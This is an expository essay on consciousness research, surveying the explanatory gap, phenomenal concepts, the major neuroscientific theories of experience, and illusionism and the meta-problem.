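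The two sides disagree about whether a genuine identity must always be derivable. A physicalist can say that the derivation works for water because people think of water in terms of what it does, such as filling lakes and falling as rain, and chemistry shows which substance does those things. If people think of pain in some more direct way, the derivation would fail for pain even if pain were a brain process.

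### Two ways of thinking about one thing

Since about 1990, many physicalists have tried to describe this more direct way of thinking. They attribute the explanatory gap to phenomenal concepts, the concepts people use to think about their own experiences. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers, 2006) describes several versions of this strategy and argues against all of them.

Brian Loar's version starts from the ability to recognise something without knowing any theory about it. A hiker might notice a cactus and think "that's another of those", without realising that it belongs to a species she has read about. She would then have two concepts of one kind of plant. Her recognitional concept picks out the cactus through something else, such as how it looks to her. Loar thought phenomenal concepts lack this intermediate step, so a person recognises pain by the pain itself.

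Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. A quotation contains the words it refers to, and on his view a thought about an experience has the form "that state: ...", with the experience, or a copy of it, filling the blank. Other philosophers have compared phenomenal concepts to words like "now". A person could know every objective fact about the history of the world and still not know what time it is, and nobody concludes from this that the present moment is non-physical.

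If any of these accounts is right, people would notice an explanatory gap even if physicalism were true. Carruthers and Veillet argue in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that however much physical information a person has received, they can always intelligibly think that all of it might be true and this feeling still be absent. The thought shows only that the person has two unconnected ways of thinking, which could both be about the same thing. Physicalists who hold this view can accept that experience is real, and even that zombies are conceivable and that Mary learns something when she first sees red.

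Chalmers granted that this would be the next best thing to a physical explanation of experience, but he argued that no version could work. Each version attributes some psychological feature to human beings, such as having Loar's recognitional concepts. The feature has to explain why people know about their experiences in the peculiar way they do, and it also has to have a physical explanation. Chalmers argued that no feature can meet both conditions. Let P stand for all the physical facts, C for the claim that people have the feature, and E for their situation as knowers, meaning which of their beliefs are true and how well justified those beliefs are. The argument is then:

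1. It is conceivable that P is true and E is false.
2. In that case, it is conceivable either that P is true without C or that C is true without E.
3. If P is conceivable without C, the physical facts do not explain why people have the feature.
4. If C is conceivable without E, the feature does not explain people's situation as knowers.
5. So either the physical facts do not explain the feature or the feature does not explain the situation.

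To support the first step, Chalmers imagined Mary's zombie twin leaving her own black-and-white room. Zombie Mary gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But she has no experience of red, so she gains nothing corresponding to Mary's substantial knowledge of what seeing red is like.

The philosopher Katalin Balog disagrees, suggesting that when a zombie says it is conscious, the word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states, so what it says is true. Chalmers replied by imagining two zombies debating whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond any function. He thought it plausible that the zombie who denied this would be right.

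Balog also imagined people called Yogis, who can recognise some of their own brain states directly even though those states do not feel like anything. Zombies might know their brain states in the same way. Chalmers answered that a Yogi who entered a new brain state would learn only something trivial, roughly that this sort of state is this sort of state, whereas Mary learns much more.

Murillo-Lara objects instead that zombies by definition lack a kind of mental state that people have. If a creature needs all of a person's psychological attributes to share that person's situation, zombies will naturally not share it, and this does not count against any particular account of phenomenal concepts. Another option is to say that phenomenal concepts put people in direct contact with the nature of their experiences. That might well explain the difference between Mary and her twin, but the contact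 would then need a physical explanation, and Chalmers saw no prospect of one.

The dilemma is unlikely to persuade a physicalist who already identifies pain with a brain process. On this view, the human word "pain" refers to a brain state, and a zombie with the same brain state would use the word in the same way. Chalmers assumes that the human word refers to something more when he claims that the zombie is mistaken. But the physicalist then has to say that Mary's discovery is no more substantial than her twin's, which is hard to believe.

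Even if the strategy succeeds, it is an odd kind of optimism about neuroscience. It would defend physicalism by showing that the gap comes from how people think, but it also implies that they would still notice the gap however much they learned about the brain.

### Explaining, predicting and controlling experience

Seth proposes a different target, the "real problem" of explaining, predicting and controlling the properties of experience in terms of mechanisms in the brain and body.

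The waterfall illusion shows what this could involve. After someone stares at a waterfall for about a minute, the rocks beside it briefly seem to drift upwards, yet never seem to get any higher. V5, an area towards the back of the brain, contains neurons that respond to movement in particular directions. The usual explanation is that watching the water makes the neurons for downward movement less responsive. When the person then looks at the rocks, the neurons for upward movement are relatively more active, so the rocks seem to rise. If other neurons track position and register no change, that would explain why the rocks seem to move without getting higher.

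An explanation like this should let researchers predict from V5 recordings which way a motionless scene will seem to drift, and roughly when the drift will stop, before the person reports anything. It should also let them control the experience, for example by stimulating neurons that respond most to leftward movement to make the rocks seem to drift left. Baetu notes that damage to V5 can leave people unable to perceive motion, and that artificially stimulating its neurons affects the motion people perceive.

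Researchers who could do all this would know much more than which brain activity goes with seeing motion. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, similarly want the field to move from neural correlates to what they call difference makers, the factors that make a difference to consciousness.

It is less clear how much of the hard problem this would solve. Why Evolution Is True's *Anil Seth on the “real” problem of consciousness* (2020) quotes a definition of the hard problem that contains two questions: why physical processes ever come with experience, and why a given process comes with an experience of, say, red rather than green. The account of the waterfall illusion makes some progress on the second question because it explains why the rocks seem to rise rather than fall, but it assumes that activity in certain neurons goes with the look of upward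 movement.

The account does not answer the first question. A brain might register upward movement without the person seeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that explaining what a person experiences leaves open what makes a state with that content conscious.

Seth expects the first question to puzzle people less as answers to the second accumulate, just as people stopped asking what the vital force was. Nobody can test this yet, because it is a prediction about what people will find puzzling. Dennett was also confident that research would dissolve the hard problem, as he argued in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018). He wanted researchers to ask what happens in the brain after content reaches consciousness, and thought the answers would reveal where people's misleading convictions about consciousness come from.

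If Seth's programme succeeds on his terms, whether it has explained experience depends on what counts as an explanation. McKilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, notes that philosophers of mind and of science have approached this question differently. Seth's programme could succeed completely if explaining something means being able to predict and control it. But if an explanation must show that the thing follows logically from the physical facts, the programme could do everything Seth hopes and still leave experience unexplained.

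### Turning the hard problem into an experiment

Some optimists think better experiments could also answer the "why" question. In *How experimental neuroscientists can fix the hard problem of consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2020) start from the view that a materialist has to explain why brain activity and experience are connected as they are rather than differently. They rely on the interventionist theory of explanation, according to which explaining something means knowing what would make it different.

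Klein and Barron want neuroscientists to develop what they call second-order interventions, which would change the relationship between brain activity and experience. Changing gear in a car is a similar intervention. Pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster, so the pedal helps to explain the speed. Changing gear alters how much difference the pedal makes, so someone who tries out the gears learns something about why the pedal and the speed are related as they are.

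An ordinary intervention on V5 would be to stimulate its neurons and check whether the person perceives motion. A second-order intervention would be to change something else, perhaps the connections between V5 and other areas, and check whether the same stimulation now produces a different experience or none. Blindness may provide a natural experiment of this kind, since in blind people the areas that normally serve vision take on work in hearing, language and arithmetic. If researchers knew which changes in the brain alter what activity in a given area feels like, they could begin to explain why it feels that way. They would also look for invariant generalisations, which still hold when researchers change other conditions.

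Klein and Barron think scientists should eventually be able to intervene safely and reliably on their own brains. They connect this with the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. In *First-Person Interventions and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, they suggest that the core of the meta-problem is that subjective experience seems arbitrary. There is no obvious reason why one pattern of brain activity should feel like pain and another like an itch. Scientists who altered their own brain activity step by step, and felt the experience change in a regular way, might stop finding the connection arbitrary.

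Current methods are a long way from this. Researchers can stimulate the brain through the skull with magnetic pulses or weak currents, but these affect fairly large areas and do not easily reach deep structures. Electrodes inside the brain are more precise but require surgery. Psychedelic drugs already let people change their own experience, but *Psychedelics and Consciousness* finds little reason to think they will help close the explanatory gap. Better methods may come, and Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth list causal interventions among the likely sources of future breakthroughs.

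Self-intervention also has a problem that no instrument can solve. In *Studying the whole of consciousness* (2025), Klein and Barron imagine a machine that could give a person exactly the experience of a bat. As with Shermer's dolphin, the person would have no human outlook while the machine was on. That outlook would return completely when the machine was turned off, and the person might have learned nothing.

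Klein and Barron answer that this argument would also rule out recovering anything of a dream or of one's younger self, which people do seem able to do. They compare understanding another creature to running an old Atari game on a laptop. The laptop contains a working copy of an Atari, and has full access to it, without becoming one. The comparison is plausible for small changes. A scientist who altered only how fast the rocks seemed to drift could easily remember how they had looked before. It is much less clear that people could build a working copy of a bat's experience in their own minds.

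A sceptic could also question whether the experiments would show that awareness is responsible for an ability. Baetu points out that when a brain injury removes both, it may have caused the two losses separately. To rule this out, researchers would need to manipulate awareness independently of everything else, and it is hard to see how they could do this when the only way to change an experience is to change the brain.

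*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment that raises a related difficulty. Researchers record the firing of every neuron in a person's brain during an experience, then play the recording back into the same neurons. If the experience returned, the neurons' influence on one another would seem not to matter, because the equipment would be making each of them fire. If it did not return, the firing alone would not be enough to produce it. But the person could not tell the researchers which had happened, since a perfect replay would presumably produce the same words either way.

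Suppose researchers overcame all of this and found exactly how each change in the brain alters experience. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* quotes the philosopher John Searle, who described three stages of research. Scientists first find a correlation, then test whether it is causal by producing or stopping consciousness, and finally look for a theory of why these causes have these effects. Second-order interventions would take researchers partway into the third stage, because they would show what the relationship between brain and experience depends on.

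Chalmers could accept every result and say that the researchers had discovered the laws that link brain processes to experience. He would still ask why those laws hold and why there is any experience for them to govern. Klein and Barron can answer that no science explains its most general laws, so it is unreasonable to demand more from neuroscience. This answer works better if the laws are few and simple. A long list of separate links between particular brain states and particular feelings would look less like physics, and people would have good reason to keep asking why each link holds.

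## How the leading brain theories account for experience

Theories of consciousness keep multiplying, and experiments have eliminated few of them. *Theories of consciousness* (Seth and Bayne, 2022) lists 22 that are, or could be, stated in terms of the brain. Kuhn's broader 2024 survey counted over 200 approaches, spanning very different views of what the world is made of. Four of the most influential brain theories are global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), recurrent processing theory, higher-order theories and predictive processing. These try to explain experience through something the brain does, whereas integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) contains statements by a leading supporter of each theory, most of them from a public debate in 2022.

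The four theories are easier to compare when applied to the same example. Suppose a face appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and the viewer sees it on some trials and misses it on others. Most research on these theories concerns why the viewer sees the face at all, not why seeing a face differs from seeing a house.

### Global neuronal workspace theory

Baars's original workspace theory was about the mind and did not specify neurons. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux began turning it into a theory of the brain in the late 1990s. In their account, many specialised processors work unconsciously and in parallel, some on faces and others on colours or words. A face triggers activity in the visual areas whether or not the viewer ends up seeing it.

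*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* gives three conditions for a viewer to become conscious of a face. First, neurons in the visual cortex must explicitly represent the face's features in their firing. Second, this activity must be strong enough and last long enough to reach another network that includes parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Third, signals traveling up from the visual areas and attention directed down from higher areas must reinforce each other until the activity sustains itself. Dehaene calls this last step ignition, and it occurs roughly 250 to 300 milliseconds after the face appears.

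Ignition activates only part of the network. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* explains that the neurons that code for the face become active together while other neurons inhibit those that code for competing objects. In the paper's computer simulation, every stimulus, however short, produced a brief pulse in the two lowest areas of the model, but only stimuli that lasted longer than a threshold set off sustained activity in the higher areas.

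Workspace neurons have long fibres that reach distant parts of the brain. Once the face has ignited them, they make information about it available to the systems for memory, planning and speech, a process Dehaene calls broadcast. This lets the viewer name the person or decide to look away.

On this theory, a viewer may miss the face because it is too faint or too brief to cause ignition, in which case it is subliminal. The viewer may also miss a face that produces a strong signal if their attention is elsewhere, and Dehaene calls such a face preconscious. The workspace handles only one item at a time, so a face that appears just after another target may enter it late, or the viewer may miss the face altogether. Psychologists call such a miss the attentional blink. Dehaene has said that evidence of people experiencing two incompatible contents at once would count against the theory.

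Some of the best evidence for ignition comes from an experiment on macaques by van Vugt, Roelfsema and colleagues (2018), which Dehaene describes in Mudrik and colleagues. The monkeys looked for a dot so faint that they reported it on only some trials. The researchers recorded from two visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. The visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex ignited when the monkeys reported a dot, even on trials without one.

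Dehaene concludes that activity in the visual areas cannot be the basis of conscious perception, because it occurred in both cases. But the trials without a dot are hard to interpret, because the monkeys may have experienced a dot that was not there or may just have been inclined to report one. Prefrontal activity could match the report in either case.

Dehaene also predicts that the workspace contains a neural code for everything a person is conscious of. In a second experiment, Bellet and colleagues got monkeys used to seeing three identical pictures followed by a different one, then occasionally broke the pattern. From the firing of prefrontal neurons, they could tell which picture the monkey was looking at, its place in the sequence and whether the sequence was unusual. This is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex carries detailed information, but Seth and Bayne caution that researchers'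 ability to read information from an area doesn't mean the rest of the brain reads it too.

Dehaene's answer to why broadcast should feel like anything is that broadcast and experience are the same thing. In *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture course on consciousness and its brain mechanisms, Dehaene (2026) says, "What we subjectively experience as consciousness is the global availability of information". The experiments can't establish this identity, because they would have come out the same way if the monkeys had already experienced the dot and broadcast only allowed them to report it.

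The theory is vague about what counts as global. It might depend on how many systems receive the information, which systems they are, or how the workspace sends it. A healthy adult's brain presumably qualifies on any of these definitions, but the choice matters a great deal for infants, people with brain damage and animals, whose brains may share information among fewer systems. The meaning of "broadcast" also becomes somewhat unclear when one tries to state it in the language of information theory, according to *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*.

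### Recurrent processing theory

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks the viewer can experience the face without any global broadcast. He divides the brain's response into four stages:

1. In the first 100 milliseconds or so, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, where neurons pick out features such as colour and orientation.
2. The sweep may continue as far as frontal areas that prepare actions, which it reaches at about 200 milliseconds.
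3. Around the same time, higher visual areas start sending signals back to lower ones, and the two go on exchanging signals.
4. The exchange may spread to frontal areas, which allows the viewer to remember the face and report it.

Lamme holds that the forward sweep is always unconscious, however far it travels, and that the third stage, local feedback, is enough for experience. He thinks the fourth stage, which corresponds to Dehaene's ignition, adds only access. Part of his evidence is that neurons in anaesthetised animals still respond to the features of a stimulus, but the signs of feedback disappear.

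Fahrenfort and colleagues (2012) found that faces people could not see still activated the fusiform face area, a region that responds especially to faces. People saw the face only when this region interacted with lower visual areas. So detecting a face is not enough for seeing one, and feedback appears to make the difference. But a supporter of GNWT can accept this and say that local feedback is a step toward ignition. To decide between the theories, researchers would need to find feedback without access and then show that it came with experience.

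A later experiment by the same group met the first of these requirements. It used Kanizsa figures, in which discs with wedges cut out make people see a shape, such as a triangle, that isn't drawn. The researchers interfered with perception by masking the figure or by presenting it during the attentional blink. In both conditions, they could decode the contrast of the discs from activity in the visual cortex. Masking disrupted the activity that distinguished the illusory shape from the separate discs, but the attentional blink did not.

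The visual cortex had evidently grouped the discs into a shape while attention was elsewhere. Lamme counts this as experience without access, while Dehaene would call it preconscious processing. Since people in the attentional blink typically report that they saw nothing, the experiment gives no independent way to tell who is right.

The same difficulty affects Lamme's argument that people experience more than they can report. If an experimenter shows an array of objects twice and changes one of them in between, most people miss the change. Landman and colleagues (2003) found that people do much better if a cue between the two arrays shows them which object to attend to. Lamme infers that they had experienced the whole first array in detail and that the second array then overwrote it. But Dehaene cites another experiment in which a cue made people conscious of a faint stimulus hundreds of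 milliseconds after it appeared. The cue in Landman's experiment might likewise have made people experience an object for the first time.

To explain why feedback is felt, Lamme points to two features of visual experience. A viewer sees a face as a single object, rather than seeing its shape, colour and position separately, and illusions persist after people learn that they are illusions. Lamme thinks local feedback explains both facts, because it combines features within the visual cortex, where general knowledge has little influence. He doubts that theories centred on the frontal cortex can explain either.

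Dehaene replies that a theory of consciousness has to explain what makes some perceptual organisation conscious, but not how the brain produces that organisation. This seems fair, because even if feedback explains why the brain combines the features of a face, it does not explain why combining them should feel like something, unless combining them is the same thing as having an experience. Lamme's theory therefore depends, like Dehaene's, on an identity between a brain process and experience that the experiments have not established.

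It is also unclear which feedback matters. The visual system alone contains many feedback connections, and Seth and Bayne want the theory's supporters to specify what kind of signalling is distinctive of consciousness. Most of the evidence comes from vision. If hearing and touch have their own feedback loops, something has to join them into a single experience. Dehaene adds that people can suddenly become conscious of having made a mistake, an experience that belongs to none of the senses.

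### Higher-order theories

Dehaene and Lamme both think the viewer becomes conscious of the face because of something that happens to the brain's representation of it. Higher-order theorists think the brain must also represent itself as seeing the face. They call the activity in the visual cortex a first-order state because it represents something in the world, and they call a representation of that state a higher-order state. Without a higher-order state, information about the face could still guide the viewer's behaviour, and the brain might even broadcast it widely, but the viewer would not consciously see the face.

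The higher-order state does not itself have to be conscious. If it did, another state would have to represent it, and so on without end. A viewer can therefore see something consciously without noticing any thought about seeing it.

The main versions of the theory differ over what the higher-order state contains. The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that it is a thought, roughly that one is seeing a face. He considers the thought sufficient for the experience, so a person could experience seeing a face with no corresponding activity in the visual system. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposes instead that a higher-order network distinguishes activity in the visual cortex that reliably reflects the outside world from activity that is only noise. Lau calls this perceptual reality monitoring.

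Stephen Fleming, another neuroscientist, has a similar theory called the higher-order state space account. In his model, the visual system identifies whether a picture shows a face or a house, and a further layer tracks how reliable that information is. This layer can be much simpler than the visual system because it does not have to repeat the details of the picture.

Rosenthal and Fleming would therefore disagree about what a person experiences when the visual system represents a house but the higher-order state represents seeing a face. Rosenthal would expect the person to experience a face, whereas in Fleming's model the content of the experience comes from the visual system. Fleming and the psychologist Axel Cleeremans are leading an adversarial collaboration to test several versions of higher-order theory.

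Higher-order theorists point out that in many experiments on consciousness, people who see a face are usually also better at identifying it than people who miss it. A difference in brain activity between them might therefore reflect better processing and have nothing to do with experience. To avoid this problem, Lau and Passingham (2006) compared conditions in which people performed equally well but differed in whether they reported seeing the stimulus, and found a difference in prefrontal cortex activity.

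This result also raises a difficulty for GNWT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the widespread activity Dehaene associates with conscious perception was not clearly visible once performance was equal. But brain imaging can miss activity, so the widespread activity may have been there. The experiment also relied on people saying whether they had seen something, so it did not separate experience from report.

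Dijkstra, Fleming and colleagues (2023) used fMRI to scan people who did not have to report what they saw or respond in any other way. They had trained these people to form two expectations at once. For example, a cue might tell someone to expect to see nothing, but also that anything they did see would be a face and not a house. The researchers then showed faces and houses hidden in visual noise, which let them violate each expectation separately. Unexpected content affected activity in visual areas, while being wrong about whether they would see anything affected activity in people's medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline of the brain.

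The brain therefore seems to keep track of what is there separately from whether anything is there, as Fleming's model requires. To support the further claim that the prefrontal signal makes a person conscious of the face, researchers would have to alter the signal and find that the person's experience changed. Some have come close by magnetically stimulating parts of the prefrontal cortex, which changed how confident people were about what they had perceived but not how well they performed. But Fleming notes that higher-order theorists do not usually equate such confidence judgements with experience.

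The theory is intuitively appealing because it would be odd to say that someone consciously saw a face if they were in no way aware of seeing it. Lau's and Fleming's versions may also explain why a face that a person sees seems really to be there. It is harder to see how one unconscious state could make a person feel anything by representing another. Seth and Bayne say that a theory that fully reduced experience to such representations would have to explain why they generate experience or are identical to it. Fleming has suggested that part of the answer may lie in the brain's ability to compare experiences, for example by registering that scarlet is closer to crimson than to blue.

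In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth also note that nobody has explained how one brain state "points" at another. The words "I see a face" are about seeing a face because of the conventions of English, but no such conventions fix what a pattern of activity in the prefrontal cortex is about. Physical connections are not enough, since the prefrontal cortex is connected to many areas. The theory also needs to explain why the brain represents one first-order state and not the others that are active at the same time.

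### Predictive processing

Supporters of predictive processing think the brain starts predicting what is on the screen before the viewer sees the face. In the usual version of the theory, higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back only the prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and the signals from the eyes. The brain can reduce this error by revising the prediction or by acting, for example by moving the eyes to get a better look.

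The calculation roughly follows Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a cause from how likely it was beforehand and how well it fits the evidence. Suppose the viewer has learned that the screen shows a face on eight trials out of ten and a house on the other two. A blurred picture then appears that a house is twice as likely as a face to produce. The odds of a face were 8 to 2, and the evidence reduces them to 8 to 4, so a face is still the better guess. If the picture is clear, and a house is 20 times as likely as a face to produce it, the odds become 8 to 40, and a house is the better guess.

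The clear picture has more influence because it is more reliable. In the theory, the brain estimates how precise its signals are and gives more weight to errors in the precise ones. Supporters equate attention with this weighting. The viewer's experience is then the brain's best guess about what is causing its signals. Seth calls perception a controlled hallucination because its content comes from the brain's predictions, which the senses keep in line with the world.

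There is extensive evidence that expectations affect perception. In experiments related to Dijkstra's, people took longer to identify a face or house when they had expected the other or had expected to see nothing. The theory also accounts for some details of binocular rivalry. On this account, the picture the viewer is not seeing keeps producing prediction errors, which build up until perception switches. One model based on this idea explains why the switches slow down when people are not paying attention, which is hard to explain if the viewer only receives signals passively.

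Suzuki and colleagues applied the theory to hallucinations, using artificial neural networks to simulate what happens when predictions become too strong relative to sensory signals. They later modelled how hallucinations differ when the cause is a neurological disorder, loss of sight or a psychedelic drug. Few other brain theories offer so much detail about what an experience is like. But the simulations show only that strong predictions could produce such hallucinations. Seth acknowledges that the evidence for prediction-error signals in the senses is mixed, and the other three theories can also allow expectations to influence what people see.

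The main gap in predictive processing is that it does not specify which predictions are conscious. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who anticipated much of the theory, described perception as unconscious inference. If people experience only some of their brain's predictions, something must distinguish those from the rest. Seth accepts that predictive processing accounts are, in general, "not (yet) 'theories of consciousness'", because they do not state what is necessary and sufficient for a person to be conscious of something.

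Other researchers have filled the gap by combining predictive processing with another theory. Fleming's model, for example, uses predictions at both of its levels. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* describes a predictive version of the workspace in which ignition happens once the brain has gathered enough evidence for a guess. These combinations explain when a guess becomes conscious, but they also take on the problems of the theories they borrow from.

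Because Seth focuses on the "real problem", he does not try to explain why a best guess is felt at all. He suggests that feelings such as emotions are the brain's best guesses about the state of the body, which help it keep the body alive. This might explain why emotions feel good or bad, whereas a face appears to be in a certain place. This view leads him to the idea that only living things can be conscious, which he calls intriguing but so far untestable.

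### Whether the theories explain access or experience

In the 2022 debate, Dehaene, Lamme and Fleming all said that they wanted to explain experience. Fleming said, "We are trying to explain the presence versus absence of phenomenal experience". Lamme distinguished experience from access and said that broadcast might be needed only for access. In his later contribution, Seth also wanted to explain what particular experiences are like.

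GNWT is harder to classify because its supporters have described its aim in different ways. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) called the problem of consciousness "conceptually simple", though empirically challenging, and introduced it with statements such as "I was not conscious of X". A later review, *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020), stated more explicitly that "the term 'consciousness' in this review will be replaced by conscious access" (quoted in *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness*). In the debate, however, Dehaene said the theory was also about what a person experiences at a given moment, and that reports were only a way of finding this out.

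These statements are consistent if experience is just access, as Dehaene believes. Someone who doubts this can still accept GNWT as a theory of access, since most of the experiments supporting it are about access. The other theories are harder to reinterpret this way. If feedback in the visual cortex turned out to be unconscious, Lamme's theory might still explain how the brain organises visual information, but it would no longer be a theory of consciousness.

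Lamme disagrees with Dehaene and Fleming about what happens when the face appears while the viewer is concentrating on something else, and the viewer later denies having seen it. Lamme thinks the viewer saw the face but cannot report it, provided there was enough feedback in the visual cortex. Dehaene and Fleming think the viewer did not see it. Lamme compared his claim to quantum physics, where people have had to accept strange conclusions because the evidence supports them. Fleming replied that a theory that departs too far from what people say about their experiences may no longer be explaining experience.

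Both have a point. People can be wrong about what they experienced a moment ago, especially if they have forgotten it. But quantum physicists can check their strange conclusions against measurements that everyone accepts, while no such measurement exists for an experience that a person denies having had. Lamme admitted that the argument between the theories "becomes almost a matter of taste", because each side uses its own criterion to decide whether the viewer was conscious of the face.

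## The view that the hard problem rests on an illusion about experience

Dehaene, Lamme and Fleming disagree about when a person experiences a face, but they agree that there is an experience to explain. Illusionists think this shared assumption contains a mistake. They accept that people see faces, taste coffee and get toothache, and that when people attend to these states, the states seem to have qualities that are private, simple and impossible to put into words. In their view, nothing has such qualities, so researchers need to explain why people are so convinced that they have them, rather than how the brain produces them.

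Only a small minority of those who work on consciousness accept this view. Chalmers rejects it, but he has said that if he were a materialist, he would be an illusionist.

### What illusionists deny

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Frankish compares experience with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Someone who saw an apparent case could revise physics to include psychic forces, try to explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or try to find the trick. Chalmers's approach to experience resembles the first response, physicalists who identify pain with a brain process choose the second, and Frankish recommends the third.

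Illusionists accept that people are sometimes in pain. On their view, a person with toothache is in a state that carries information about where the trouble is, takes over their attention and makes them desperate for it to stop. Illusionists deny only that the state has a further quality, a simple feel of painfulness, which introspection reveals. In Frankish's account, introspection detects a complicated physical state but not its details, so the state seems to be one simple feel.

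The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey illustrates the idea with the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions. Richard Gregory built a real object that looks like this triangle from the right angle and like an ungainly construction from most others. Humphrey thinks some brain states similarly look unremarkable to an outside observer but seem impossible in introspection. People who know how Gregory's object works still see a triangle, and Frankish expects people who accept illusionism to still feel inclined to believe in the special qualities.

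Illusionists can keep Nagel's phrase "something it is like". Frankish suggests that an experience is like something for a creature if the creature represents the experience to itself. In this sense there is something it is like to be a zombie, because a zombie's introspection works just as a person's does. He thinks people who picture zombies as dark inside are mistakenly imagining creatures whose introspection differs from ours.

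Many physicalists hold the milder view that the qualities of experience are real but not private or indescribable. Frankish calls this weak illusionism and doubts that it is stable. He cannot see what is left of the qualities once privacy, simplicity and the rest are given up, except physical properties that make people believe in them. Chalmers agrees that the milder view leaves the hard problem unsolved, but his reason is that the problem arises as long as there is something it is like to be a person, whether or not anyone can describe it.

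### Dennett's case against qualia

Philosophers often call the supposed qualities of experience qualia. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) wrote that qualia are traditionally thought to be ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known to the person who has them. He argued that no property of experience is special in these four ways, though he did not deny "the reality of conscious experience" and granted that experiences have properties.

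His best-known example concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the taste of Maxwell House constant. Both loved the coffee when they started, but six years later neither likes it. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says that his standards are the same but that the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some later part of the system.

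Either man could be wrong. The coffee's taste might have changed for Chase too gradually for him to notice, and Sanborn might be misremembering how good it used to be. Dennett allowed that tests could help. If Chase couldn't recognise the same coffee when he tasted it again a few minutes later, he would have little basis for his opinion about how it tasted six years ago. But then Chase would be relying on outside evidence to learn about his own qualia, much as he might use a thermometer to check for a fever.

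Dennett also imagined a surgeon rewiring Chase's sense of taste so that sugar tastes salty. Chase gradually adapts until he calls sugar sweet again and no longer wants gravy on his ice cream. Sugar may once again taste to him as it used to, or it may still taste salty while his memory of how it used to taste has changed to match. Chase cannot tell which, and Dennett argued that physiology could not settle it either. Even if scientists found that the adaptation took place where the brain compares new tastes with remembered ones, they would still not know whether the quale comes before or after the comparison.

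This argument is strong against the idea that people know directly whether their qualia have changed, but weaker against the more modest claim that Chase knows what the coffee tastes like now. Dennett replied that if nothing follows from this knowledge, not even whether Chase or Sanborn is right, there is little point in claiming to have it. A believer in qualia could accept that people are bad at comparing tastes across six years and still insist that there is a taste to compare.

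In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett likened consciousness to the icons on a computer screen. There is no actual folder inside the computer, but a user can control the machine by dragging a folder icon without knowing how the machine works. Frankish notes that Dennett did not believe in an inner screen with somebody watching it. For Dennett, the illusion consists of the judgements people make about their inner lives, which many unconscious processes produce together.

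### Why people think there is a hard problem

The comparison with icons does little to explain how the illusion comes about. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) set out the task more precisely as the meta-problem, which is to explain why people think consciousness is hard to explain. They say things like "It is hard to see how consciousness could be physical", and they tend to judge that Mary learns something or that zombies are conceivable. Saying and judging are functions, so the meta-problem is one of the easy problems, and the methods of psychology and neuroscience should apply to it.

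Chalmers wants the explanation of why people believe in experience to be topic-neutral, meaning roughly that it should not mention consciousness. It may be true that people believe in experience because they have it, but that explanation would leave experience itself to be explained, which turns the easy problem back into the hard one.

One could test a topic-neutral explanation by building it into a computer program and checking whether its output matches what people say about experience. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris made a first attempt with a simple program based on a theorem prover. Some of its reports are structured like human reports about experience, although Chalmers expects most people to deny that anything so simple is conscious. The program is far too limited to solve the meta-problem, but it shows that a system can produce roughly this kind of report for reasons with no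 obvious connection to experience.

### The debunking argument

If there is a complete explanation of this sort, illusionists can use it to argue that beliefs about experience have no support. Chalmers, who does not accept the argument, states it as follows:

1. People's beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation, and that explanation is independent of consciousness itself.
2. If beliefs about consciousness can be explained in this way, they are not justified.
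3. So people's beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

People reason this way about other things, such as flying saucers. If psychologists could fully explain reports of flying saucers by tiredness, weather balloons and films, the reports would no longer be evidence that they exist. Flying saucers might still exist, but the reports would be correct only by luck. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could justify confidence in consciousness once researchers have explained away every intuition about it in the same way. He thinks a person's conviction that they are conscious is poor evidence, because even opponents of physicalism grant that zombies would insist on it just as strongly.

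The argument's force depends largely on what "independent" means. Chalmers observes that a neuroscientist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing only the person's brain. The same brain activity could occur without a table, but the belief is still justified if a table caused it. The second premise is plausible only if experience neither causes our beliefs about it nor is part of what produces them, and a solution to the meta-problem would not by itself establish that.

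Physicalists who think pain is a brain process can therefore resist the argument fairly easily, by saying that the explanation does mention pain, under its scientific name. Chalmers has a harder time, but he suggests two replies. One is that experience might be what carries out the processes that physics describes only from the outside. The other is that direct acquaintance with experience justifies beliefs about it without any causal support, which is also his answer to the similar objection about zombies. But he also thinks the processes physics describes could have occurred without experience, which makes it look like a lucky coincidence that what people say about experience is true. He admits that this sense of coincidence is hard to avoid entirely.

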